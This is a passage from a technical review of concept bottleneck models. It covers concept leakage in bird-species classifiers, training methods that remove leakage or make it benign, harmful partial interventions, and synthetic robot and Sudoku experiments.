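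The CBM's gaps are much smaller, at 1.0 and 3.6 points. An ordinary CBM has no vectors that bypass its scores, so the gaps may come largely from a difference in training. Its label predictor was trained together with the image network, while the probe was trained afterwards on fixed scores.

Even when the gap is small, the scores can carry information beyond the attributes. The CBM trained on per-photograph labels reaches 57.2% accuracy through its scores, about 20 points above the classifiers that received the true labels. It also isn't good at detecting attributes in individual photographs. It gets 80% of them right, but that figure is probably high because most attributes are absent from most birds, so "no" is usually correct. Its AUC for concepts is 0.64, which is closer to guessing than to perfect detection.

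The yes-or-no column shows that the probe does not always need the decimals in the scores. With voted labels, converting the scores to yes or no lowers its accuracy by less than a point. Saralajew and colleagues also compared the CEM's yes-or-no list for each bird with every species' voted list and chose the species with the fewest mismatches. This lookup was right 70.5% of the time. When a model has learned to output a species' typical attributes, the pattern of yeses and noes is enough to identify the species.

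### Narrowing the region behind each score

Any species information in the scores that the attributes don't supply must come from the photograph. Standard image networks compute every concept from features that cover most or all of the picture, so the score for "curved beak" can depend on the wings, the posture or the background.

Saralajew and colleagues built a model that limits this. It uses BagNet, an image network in which each feature depends only on a small square of pixels. For each concept, the model compares every square with a learned vector and uses the best match as the score. They trained the model only on the voted concept labels, then used a linear probe to measure how well the fixed scores identify the species. They varied the size of the squares in images 224 pixels wide and used a standard network, ResNet50, for comparison.

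| Region behind each feature | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy recovered from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8 | 72 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

The first restriction causes the largest drop in species accuracy, 29 points, but lowers concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from outside the small area where a person would look for the attribute. The results for smaller squares are harder to interpret. A 9-pixel square is too small to contain the shape of a wing or a pattern of stripes, so some of the accuracy is lost because real evidence about the attributes has been removed.

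Saralajew and colleagues caution that replacing ResNet50 with BagNet changes the image region each feature depends on, but may also make the network weaker in general. Separating the two effects would take an end-to-end model built on the same small squares. They present the sweep as evidence about where species information enters the scores, not as an exact breakdown.

The effect of training on the species labels is clearer because the network stays the same. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised the species accuracy recovered from its concept scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

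They also found species information in the size of the scores. In an ordinary CBM, a score depends on how closely the photograph's feature vector aligns with the concept's direction and on the vector's length. A long vector pushes many concepts towards "yes" at once. In a separate experiment, they removed the effect of length. Concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

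### The head as a stand-in for the tail

A small square limits how much of the bird a feature can cover, but the model may still use the wrong square. Margeloiu and colleagues had already found signs of this problem with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a score. Their maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, though the researchers acknowledge that the mapping methods may be at fault. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turned this kind of check into a benchmark that scores whether a model predicts each concept from the right region. Saralajew and colleagues report that most concepts in standard CBMs fail it.

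The BagNet model makes the test more direct, because each score comes from one known square. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that square lay within about 34 pixels of the body part the concept describes. They trained one version on each set of labels. The table gives the percentage of scores that passed.

| Body part | Voted labels | Per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80 | 59 |
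| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With voted labels, the model predicts wing, body and tail concepts mostly from the head. This works because every photograph of a species has the same list of attributes, and the head best distinguishes one species from another. A model that recognises the head of a blue jay can predict its tail colour without using the tail. This probably also explains how the 33-pixel model matches over 90% of the voted labels, even though a model that agreed perfectly with the crowdworkers would match only 82%.

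Per-photograph labels weaken the shortcut but don't remove it. A tail that is out of view no longer counts as present, but tails and legs remain hard to locate. The test covers only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present, so it leaves out cases where the model predicts one that is absent.

### Blurring the evidence

If a model predicts "black wing" from the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on the 33-pixel model and the CEM, both trained on voted labels, and used blurring a random area as the control. The two models score on different scales, so each result should be compared only with its own control.

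In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the relevant body part lowered a concept's score by 0.44 on average, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.14. This would be expected if the model predicts many of those other concepts from the head.

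The CEM's concept scores run from 0 to 1. Blurring the relevant part of the image lowered them by 0.03, barely more than blurring a random area did, but it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A birdwatcher comparing the scores before and after the blur would see almost no difference that could explain the new prediction.

Earlier masking experiments, which Saralajew and colleagues cite, had similar results. In one, hiding either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed a CEM's concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points. In another, label-free concept models kept 87–90% of a concept's score after the researchers deleted the region that showed the concept.

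### Whether the extra information does harm

Probes show what information a model's scores contain, but not how much of it the model uses. Almudévar and colleagues found the viewing angle in layers that didn't need it. The CEM results are stronger evidence of use. CEM is more accurate than its readable scores can support, so its label predictor must be using something else.

Whether this matters depends on what people want from the concepts. If they want only an accurate species name, recognising a jay by its head is a good method. If they want to know why the model chose that name, a list of attributes it associates with the species, rather than detects in the image, is misleading. If they want to correct the model, they need the answer to change sensibly when they change a concept, and the audit doesn't test that. Saralajew and colleagues test only whether each score responds to the evidence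 a person would check, which they consider a precondition.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that evidence of harm from leakage is often inconclusive, partly because a concept model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its answers even without leakage. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage may be harmless and don't propose removing all of it. They want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. They studied only one dataset, with unusually flawed labels, so their percentages don't apply to concept models in general.

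On CUB, Koh and colleagues' joint model was only 2.4 points less accurate than their standard network. But if its scores resemble those in the audit, they carried species cues as well as attributes, and a layer limited to the named attributes would probably reduce accuracy much more. The drop from 72% to 43% roughly indicates how much, though part of it may come from the change of network.

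## Training experiments: removing leakage or making it harmless

If leaked information supplies part of a concept model's accuracy, developers can train the model not to leak and accept whatever accuracy they lose. Or they can keep the extra information but store it apart from the concepts, so that it doesn't interfere when someone corrects a concept.

### Hard concepts

The simplest way to stop leakage is to give the label predictor only yes-or-no values, so that it can't learn to use extra information hidden in decimal scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the yes-or-no values hard concepts and the decimal scores soft concepts. Their hard model uses independent training. To classify a photograph, it samples 200 lists of yes-or-no values from the concept network's probabilities and averages the label predictor's outputs.

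Hard models can lose accuracy because concepts are missing and because they predict each concept separately. Suppose a photograph is so dark that a wing could equally well be black or grey. If the model draws the two colours separately, a quarter of its concept lists will have both and another quarter will have neither. Havasi and colleagues fix this with an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts each concept in turn from the photograph and the values it has already drawn. Once it has drawn "black wing", it can make "grey wing" very unlikely.

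They tested these models on CUB and on hospital records, where the task is to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 using concepts such as "severe fever". The concepts are complete on both tasks, so missing concepts don't explain the differences. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A concept list counts as right only if every entry is right.

| Model | Bird species | Bird concept list | Warning score | Hospital concept list |
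|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training | 82.7 | 47.9 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| Soft, independent training | 72.8 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| Hard | 79.5 | 68.0 | 46.6 | 38.7 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7 | 81.4 | 48.5 | 41.0 |

Compared with the joint soft model, hard concepts lower accuracy by 3.2 points on birds, and the autoregressive predictor recovers 2.2 of those points. On the hospital records, it recovers the whole loss and slightly more. It also takes about five times as long to train on birds and seven times as long on the hospital records. The bird comparison somewhat favours the hard models, because they have a two-layer label predictor and the soft models have a linear one.

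Corrections also worked better on the hard models. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true values, the hard models improved, but the joint soft models quickly became less accurate because each correction erased the information hidden in a score.

But hard concepts don't guarantee that the model finds each attribute in the picture. The autoregressive model gets all 112 bird concepts right almost exactly as often as it gets the species right. It may be recognising the species after sampling a few attributes, then filling in the rest from that species' voted list.

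### Penalties on leakage

Almudévar and colleagues keep the numerical scores but add a penalty to the training loss that pulls each score towards 3 if its concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. The penalty grows with the squared distance from that target. They also add random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain. They use the same shortened concept lists as in their leakage tests. The table shows task accuracy in per cent as the penalty gets stronger.

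| Task | End-to-end | Ordinary CBM | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm (MPI3D) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 46.0 | 24.9 |
| Objects in drawn rooms (Shapes3D) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.2 | 30.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72.1 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 77.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 91.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 88.7 |

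On the first two tasks, nearly all the task accuracy depended on leakage, because the listed concepts barely predict an object's shape. The strongest penalty lowers task accuracy much less on photographs, by 2.4 to 4.1 points. Concept accuracy hardly changes, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost task accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because it came from information outside the concepts.

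On CIFAR-10, most of the leakage that the test can detect remained even under the strongest penalty. The ordinary concept layer removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes, and the layer with the strongest penalty removed 17.6%. The small accuracy losses on photographs therefore don't show that a leak-free model would be nearly as accurate.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that accuracy can even rise when training penalises the information that the concepts hold about the photograph and rewards information about the answer. On CUB, this raised a joint soft model from 70.8% to 72.7% and cut a measure of unintended information in its scores from 4.69 to 2.01. On aPY, a set of object photographs, two versions of the penalty raised accuracy from 79.7% to 85.0% and 86.0%, close to the end-to-end model's 86.6%. Results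 on AwA2 were mixed.

It isn't clear that removing information caused these gains. By Galliamov and colleagues' estimates, the ordinary CBMs held less information about the photographs than the penalised ones. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful details as well as useless ones. Their ordinary bird model was also about 12 points less accurate than Havasi and colleagues' joint model, so it may have had more room to improve. Even with the penalty, the bird model was 19 points behind their end-to-end network, which reached 91.9%.

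### Separating the extra information

A hard model cannot make up for missing concepts, so Havasi and colleagues also trained models with a side channel, which for birds consisted of 100 unnamed yes-or-no units. They varied how many groups of concepts the model received. With few groups, the hard autoregressive model was far less accurate than a joint soft model, and the side channel closed the gap.

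Users can also switch off the side channel. A small extra network learns the typical values of the unnamed units for a given list of concepts, and the model uses these instead of the actual values. The model is then about as accurate as one built without a side channel. A user can therefore choose between a more accurate answer that the concepts only partly explain and a less accurate one that depends on the concepts alone.

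*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines any accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts as leakage, except in models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that limit.

### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. A leak-free model must lose accuracy because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and user studies suggest that people are unwilling to give up accuracy for interpretability. So a practical concept model needs access to information that its concepts don't contain.

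On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The concept layer consists of the parts that a correction overwrites and a residual, R, that it leaves unchanged. C stands for the true concepts, X for the photograph and Y for the species.

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual holds everything the photograph reveals about the species beyond the concepts. If beak shape isn't on the list, the residual has to supply it.
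- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). Here C̄ᵢ is the part that a correction to concept i overwrites, Rᵢ is that concept's share of the residual, Ĉ₋ᵢ is the model's representation of all the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ is their true values. The overwritten part should add as much to the rest of the layer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the residual holds a second copy of the wing colour, correcting "black wing" leaves that copy in place, and the answer may not change.

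To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The model replaces all its predicted concepts with the true values, predicts the species again and pays the usual loss for mistakes. The label predictor now receives C and R, so the lowest log loss it can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The model can't change H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known, so it can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), the information that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that corrections are already localized and that the label predictor is flexible enough.

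No term in the loss enforces localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. If the true wing colour is always in the same unit, the label predictor has little need to learn it from anywhere else. In one experiment, a network trained with the new term but no concept loss learned to respond to corrections, and the units assigned to concepts began to predict those concepts with an AUC of about 0.81.

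### The test with 22 bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga made CUB incomplete by keeping a random quarter of its attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones, trained with the corrected-concepts term. The baseline was an independently trained CBM, chosen because it leaks very little.

The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, and the baseline identified 47.6%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the baseline was with all 22 concepts corrected. So concept errors can't explain the whole gap, and the hybrid must be using information that the 22 concepts lack. The baseline has a linear label predictor, so a more flexible leak-free model might narrow the gap a little.

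When some concepts were missing, correcting the others did almost nothing for the large hybrid unless the extra term was included. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model responded to corrections even without the term, though some only slightly. So on this dataset, leakage weakens corrections more when concepts are missing.

The effect of corrections also depends on where the model stores the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiment on AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 attributes. Ordinary joint CBMs trained with the new term were more accurate than the independent model at first, but lost accuracy as corrections were applied. An ordinary CBM can store extra information only in its concept scores, so each correction erases some of it, while a hybrid also has unnamed units that corrections don't overwrite.

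For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units with the largest weights in the label predictors of the hybrid and the leak-free model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid uses the concepts in much the same way as a model that researchers already call interpretable.

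### What a reader of the concepts learns

The five largest weights can be a poor guide to what decides an answer. Suppose five concepts each add 2 to a species' total and the 500 unnamed units each add 0.1. The five largest weights all belong to concepts, but the concepts add 10 in total and the unnamed units add 50. The unnamed units seem to matter a great deal in the real hybrid, because it correctly identified at least a quarter of the test birds that the leak-free model got wrong using the same 22 concepts. For those birds, a reader who sees only the concepts probably can't tell why the model chose the species.

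A good response to corrections does not show that a model relies only on its concepts. Debot and Marra point out that a model can rely heavily on its concepts and still get much of its information from a side channel. In their experiments, models trained only for accuracy depended on the side channel even when the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them.

Developers can sometimes reduce a model's dependence on the side channel with little loss of accuracy. Debot and Marra added a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions with the side channel on and off. On a task of judging whether a celebrity looks young, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The largest weights shifted from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. This result comes from a single task with two possible answers, and 22 concepts may omit far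 more of the information needed to distinguish 200 species.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, since experts often explain only part of their own reasoning. A leak-free model with the same incomplete list can't give a full explanation either, so choosing it sacrifices a lot of accuracy without improving the explanation.

This reply is convincing for someone who mainly wants the right species and a way to correct mistakes, but weaker for someone who wants to check the model's reasoning. The listed concepts don't cover everything that makes a bird a crow, but a leak-free model's answer follows from them, so a reader can reproduce the answer and find the concept behind a mistake. The hybrid can get all 22 concepts right and still give the wrong answer for a reason that isn't on the list.

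### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later found that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections (*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, 2026). They call a correction harmful if it raises the model's average loss, and they prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly does.

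The proof uses an example that can be illustrated with two lamps. The answer is 1 point if the left lamp is on, plus 3 points if the right one is. Only the left lamp is a named concept. The residual records whether the right lamp matches the model's *prediction* for the left one, and the label predictor works out the right lamp's state from that prediction and the residual.

1. The left lamp is on and the right one is off, so the true answer is 1.
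2. The model wrongly predicts that the left lamp is off. The right lamp is also off, so the residual records "same".
3. From "left off" and "same", the label predictor infers that both lamps are off and answers 0, which is wrong by 1.
4. A person corrects the left lamp to "on", but the residual still says "same". The label predictor infers that both lamps are on and answers 4, which is wrong by 3.

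The correction was accurate, but it changed how the label predictor used the residual. Making the right lamp worth more points can make the harm arbitrarily large. The two conditions leave out how the label predictor responds when only one part of its input changes, and the example shows that this matters. It isn't evidence of what training will produce, since the corrected-concepts term would penalise this model heavily.

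The corrected-concepts term is also limited because it tests the model only with every concept corrected, while a birdwatcher might correct three out of 50. Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on CUB, after finding similar problems on synthetic data. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained three hybrid models on each set and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

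With no special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198, so the models did worse with true concepts than with their own predictions. After training with the corrected-concepts term, correcting all 50 lowered the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Correction tended to do more harm with concept sets that left out more information about the species.

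Verghese and colleagues therefore add another term, which penalises any increase in loss after one more correction. This term cut the share of orders with a harmful step to 51.4%, and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy barely changed, at 77.9% with neither term, 78.2% with the first and 78.1% with both. The mean squared error of concept predictions rose slightly, from 0.141 with neither term to 0.146 with both.

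An order counts as harmful however small the increase, so 91.2% sounds worse than it is. But the losses are averages over many photographs, which can hide a large error on a single bird. The orders were also random, whereas a birdwatcher would probably start with the parts that are easiest to see. The experiment doesn't measure how often those corrections do harm.

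## Synthetic tasks: cases where the right concepts are known

When a concept model loses accuracy on real photographs, it is hard to tell whether the cause is an incomplete concept list, annotation mistakes, or a poor architecture. In a synthetic task, researchers write the rule that determines the answer and generate the images from it, so they know the right concepts and can change one thing at a time. If accuracy falls when they change only the concept list, that change caused the drop.

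Skirzyński and colleagues built two such tasks, one about identifying robots and one about checking Sudoku boards. They compared four kinds of concept model with an end-to-end network and averaged most results over ten training runs.

### Identifying robots

The robots belong to two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot gets a score based on its body parts:

score = 6 × (how many of these it has: closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears) + 8 if its feet are pointy − 3 if it has knees − 2 if it has elbows − 16.5

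Robots are nearly always Glorps if their score is positive and Drents if it is negative. About 8% of robots score within half a point of zero, and 11% of those get the opposite label. Someone who knew every body part would be right 99% of the time.

The CBM has seven concepts, covering every part in the rule except the elbows. Without corrections, its accuracy is 84.5%, about 3 points below the end-to-end network's accuracy of about 88%. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the CBM's predictions about knees are no better than guesses. Accuracy rose to 92.0% when Skirzyński and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true values on robots where this was likely to change the answer. Correcting only one concept per robot raised it to 91.8%.

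Because the rule is known, we can calculate how close these figures are to the best possible accuracy. If each body part is equally likely to take either form, a predictor that knows the seven concepts but not the elbows can be right at most 93% of the time, and the corrected CBM is close to that limit. A predictor that knows everything except the knees and elbows can reach about 91%, so the end-to-end network isn't far below what the small images allow. The corrected CBM outperforms it partly because the corrections supply information that the images don't show, as an expert with a sharper picture could.

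### A missing concept

Skirzyński and colleagues then changed only the concept list. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but feet come in ten shapes, and only six appear on the training robots. Annotators who didn't know the rule might list those six shapes as separate concepts, which would bring the list to 12. The test robots have all ten shapes equally often, so 40% of them have feet that match nothing on the list. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so the concept layer cannot record whether their feet are pointy.

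The table gives accuracy in per cent with the seven true concepts and with the 12 discovered ones. "Corrected" means that every concept could be replaced with its true value.

| Model | True concepts | True, corrected | Discovered concepts | Discovered, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
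| ECBM | 87.3 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

With the discovered concepts, the CBM's accuracy deficit relative to the end-to-end network grows to about 10 points, and about 2 points remain even after corrections. With every concept corrected, the CBM is right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others. About 77% is the highest accuracy possible under the rule without knowing the foot shape, so a better label predictor couldn't close this gap.

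The other three designs, CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM, might have closed the accuracy gap, because information from the image can bypass their named concepts. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution, and ECBM uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and to predict the answer. When using the discovered concepts, none of the three beat the end-to-end network, though the CEM roughly matched it after a few corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause.

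- The CEM's vectors contained the missing information, but its label predictor made little use of it. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell from their vectors whether the feet were pointy 99% of the time. Probes trained on familiar feet were right about 30% to 90% of the time on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The CEM's label predictor also had only familiar feet to learn from.
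- Correcting ProbCBM erased information. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For concepts that the model can't detect, such as knees, those two vectors are nearly identical, so the correction adds almost nothing.
- Learning the incomplete concepts made ECBM's encoding of the image less useful. Without the concept terms in its training loss, ECBM was about 8 points more accurate. Before any correction it predicts the answer from the image, so this loss came from the training and not from a bottleneck.

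A concept embedding model beat its baseline on celebrity faces even though its concept list omitted two of the eight attributes. But the training faces included every value of those two attributes, so this was an easier test than a foot shape that never appears in training.

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on birds. They generated 38,400 images based on 33 CUB species, substituting particular attributes, and found that CBMs struggled to identify the right concepts. A model that recognises a species and predicts its usual attributes would be expected to struggle in this way.

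### When correct corrections do harm

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three automatic alternatives to hand-labelled concepts, all with a label-free CBM. In the first, CLIP labelled the 12 discovered concepts. In the second, a language model wrote a new list of 12. The third used 12 single words ranked by CLIP.

The table's first two columns show percentage accuracy on all robots. The last two show the average change, in percentage points, on only the robots that received corrections.

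| Concept set | Before corrections | All corrected | Change with the model's own answers | Change with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5 | 92.0 | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Discovered | 77.6 | 85.7 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 | −5.2 | −5.2 |

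Supplying true values made the models with automatic concepts less accurate, and the CBM with CLIP's labels ended up barely better than guessing. The column for the model's own answers helps to explain the drop. In a label-free CBM, a correction replaces a concept's exact score with a standard high or low score, and this column shows the accuracy when that replacement uses the yes or no the model had already predicted. A person reading the concepts would see no change, so any loss of accuracy must come from discarding the exact score. That loss was as large as the loss with true values for two of the concept sets and accounted for most of it for the third, so these models were relying on leakage.

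The same check shows that each correction to the CEM erases some information and adds some, so it helps only if it adds more than it erases. With the true concepts, feeding the CEM's own answers back to it lowered accuracy by 16.4 points on the affected robots, while supplying true values raised it by 18.0 points.

Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar problem with photographs of 25 CUB species. Correcting every concept lowered a label-free CBM's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on the crowdworkers' original labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. This comparison used one training run, but in several runs on skin images, corrections also helped a model with clinicians' concepts and not a label-free one.

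### Imperfect corrections

Real people make mistakes, so Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. They compared this expert with a language model that was right about 80% of the time overall. On the true and discovered concepts, the expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, while the language model's corrections gave it 11%.

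The difference came almost entirely from knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The language model was right about knees only half the time. With the true concepts and one correction per robot, accuracy was 88.6% when the expert made the corrections and 83.9% when the language model did. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, accuracy became 84.0% with the expert and 88.5% with the language model. A corrector's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness.

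The expert raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting every concept. Some of the later corrections probably replaced right predictions with wrong ones.

A developer's assumptions can also remove most of the benefit of corrections. Suppose a developer decides that having knees should never count against a robot being a Glorp. Knees do count against it under the real rule, so training sets the weight on knees to zero. This makes the model more accurate before corrections, because it no longer uses random guesses about knees. But correcting every concept then adds only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model. A developer who tested the models only without corrections would choose the constrained one, even though the unconstrained one is more accurate once an expert corrects the concepts.

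### Checking Sudoku boards

A completed Sudoku board is valid if every row, column and 3 × 3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. That makes 27 yes-or-no concepts, all of which must be true. Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards with handwritten entries, half of them valid, and used 600 for training. A separate network reads the digits for every model, including the end-to-end one, so the models differ only in how they use the digits to classify a board.

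The models could decline to answer when they were unsure. The researchers used validation data to set a confidence threshold for each model, aiming for 99% accuracy on the boards it answered. The table gives the percentage of boards each model answered without human help, for sharp and blurry images.

| Model | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 2.6 | 4.3 |
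| CBM | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| CEM | 72.5 | 36.4 |
| ProbCBM | 79.5 | 39.6 |
| ECBM | 53.1 | 34.5 |

The 77-point gap between the CBM and the end-to-end network is in the share of boards each can answer with 99% accuracy, not in overall accuracy. A network can be right about most boards and still be unable to pick out a large group on which it is right 99% of the time. The share answered depends heavily on the accuracy target. At a 90% target, the CBM answers 99.4% of the sharp boards.

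Skirzyński and colleagues think the CBM does better because the concepts split a hard rule into parts that are easier to learn. The end-to-end network gets one label per board, 600 in total, and the label "invalid" doesn't show where the mistake is. The CBM also gets 27 concept labels per board, which adds 16,200 labels. It can learn to check a row from the labels for rows, and its label predictor then only has to learn that every check must pass.

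In two other experiments, networks struggled to learn the rule from verdicts alone. In *NeuPSL* (2022), which presents a method for combining networks with logical rules, a network trained on 64 examples couldn't tell whether 4 × 4 boards were valid, even when it received the true digits. In *A-NeSI* (2022), an ordinary image network scored 51% on both 4 × 4 and 9 × 9 boards, where guessing gets 50%. A system with the Sudoku rules built in scored 90% on the smaller boards and 62% on the larger ones. Both experiments used very few boards, so they don't show that a network could never learn the rule.

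In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) found the same pattern with far more data. They designed a task and trained a network to learn intermediate concepts first. It solved the task perfectly from tens of thousands of examples, while every other method they tried, including decision trees and boosting, did no better than chance. They suggest that the difficulty comes from learning two highly nonlinear steps at once.

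### Concept labels as extra training information

Suppose a model checks every constraint on a Sudoku board except columns 4 and 5. It gives the wrong verdict only when those two columns contain the only mistakes, which is rare, so training on verdicts alone may take a long time to reveal the problem. With concept labels for each constraint, any board with a repeated digit in column 4 reveals it. *CoT Information* (2025) defines a measure of how much faster labelled steps rule out wrong hypotheses than final answers do.

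*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers models that apply the same rule T times in a row. It proves that the number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to T if the data show only the final result, but has an upper limit that doesn't depend on T if they show every step. For some kinds of rule, though, the number barely grows with T even when the data show only final results.

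The gap can be even larger when computing time is limited. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some tasks no efficient algorithm that learns from final answers alone can do meaningfully better than guessing. Neural networks can learn the same tasks efficiently when the training data include the right intermediate steps.

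These proofs concern what the training data contain and don't show that the answer has to pass through a bottleneck. A multitask network that learned the 27 Sudoku concepts alongside the verdict might get much of the same benefit, but Skirzyński and colleagues didn't include one. Their CBM has a second advantage, because its design groups the digits by row, column and block, while the end-to-end network has to discover those groups. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy the bottleneck loses when both models have the same data and resources.

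The task also suits concept models unusually well because Sudoku is defined by a list of constraints. Skirzyński and colleagues say their results depend on this structure, and they expect them to carry over to jobs such as checking forms, where many conditions must all hold. They also warn that simplified tasks may overstate how well the models would do on real data.

### How concept errors accumulate

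Splitting a decision into parts also creates more places for it to go wrong. If a model predicts each of the 27 Sudoku concepts wrongly with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the share of valid boards with at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

With an error rate of 1%, 24% of valid boards have at least one check wrong, and with a rate of 3%, 56% do. Errors matter less on invalid boards, because one more failed check doesn't change the verdict. If half the boards are valid and the label predictor applies the rule strictly, overall accuracy falls by about 12 and 28 points, respectively.

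Real errors are not independent. The table compares the formula with what Skirzyński and colleagues measured.

| | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts predicted wrongly | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Boards with a wrong concept, by the formula | 50% | 89% |
| Boards with a wrong concept, measured | 25% | 59% |

The formula overestimates how many boards are affected because a single misread digit can affect its row, column and block together, which concentrates the errors on fewer boards. It is more accurate when applied to individual digits. The network misread 0.3% of digits in the sharp images and 1.1% in the blurry ones. Independent errors at those rates across 81 cells would affect 22% and 59% of boards, close to the measured figures.

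Small concept errors still have a large effect. Lower resolution reduced concept accuracy by about 5 points but cut the share of boards that the CBM answered by 21 points, from 79.8% to 58.8%. Half the test boards are valid, and concept errors made roughly 20% of those look invalid at the higher resolution and 56% at the lower one (10% and 28% of all test boards).

Having a person check the concepts recovers only some of this loss. With every concept on the unanswered boards verified, the CBM answered 88.5% of boards at either resolution. The rest of the loss remains because the label predictor learned the rule imperfectly. Given a board with exactly two broken constraints and all 27 concepts correct, it still assigned an average probability of 89% to the board being valid. A developer who knows the rule can write it into the model instead. In a separate test, Skirzyński and colleagues flipped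 30% of the training verdicts at random. This lowered accuracy by about 20 points for the end-to-end network and about 5 for the CBM with a learned label predictor, but had no effect on a CBM with the rule written in.

Errors also accumulate when a system solves a puzzle from an image. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks* (2021) describes a system that read 98.6% of the digits in easy Sudoku puzzles correctly but completed only 65.4% of the puzzles. A purely neural solver cited in the same paper reached 63.2% with nine times as much training data, so a system without the readable step would not necessarily do better.

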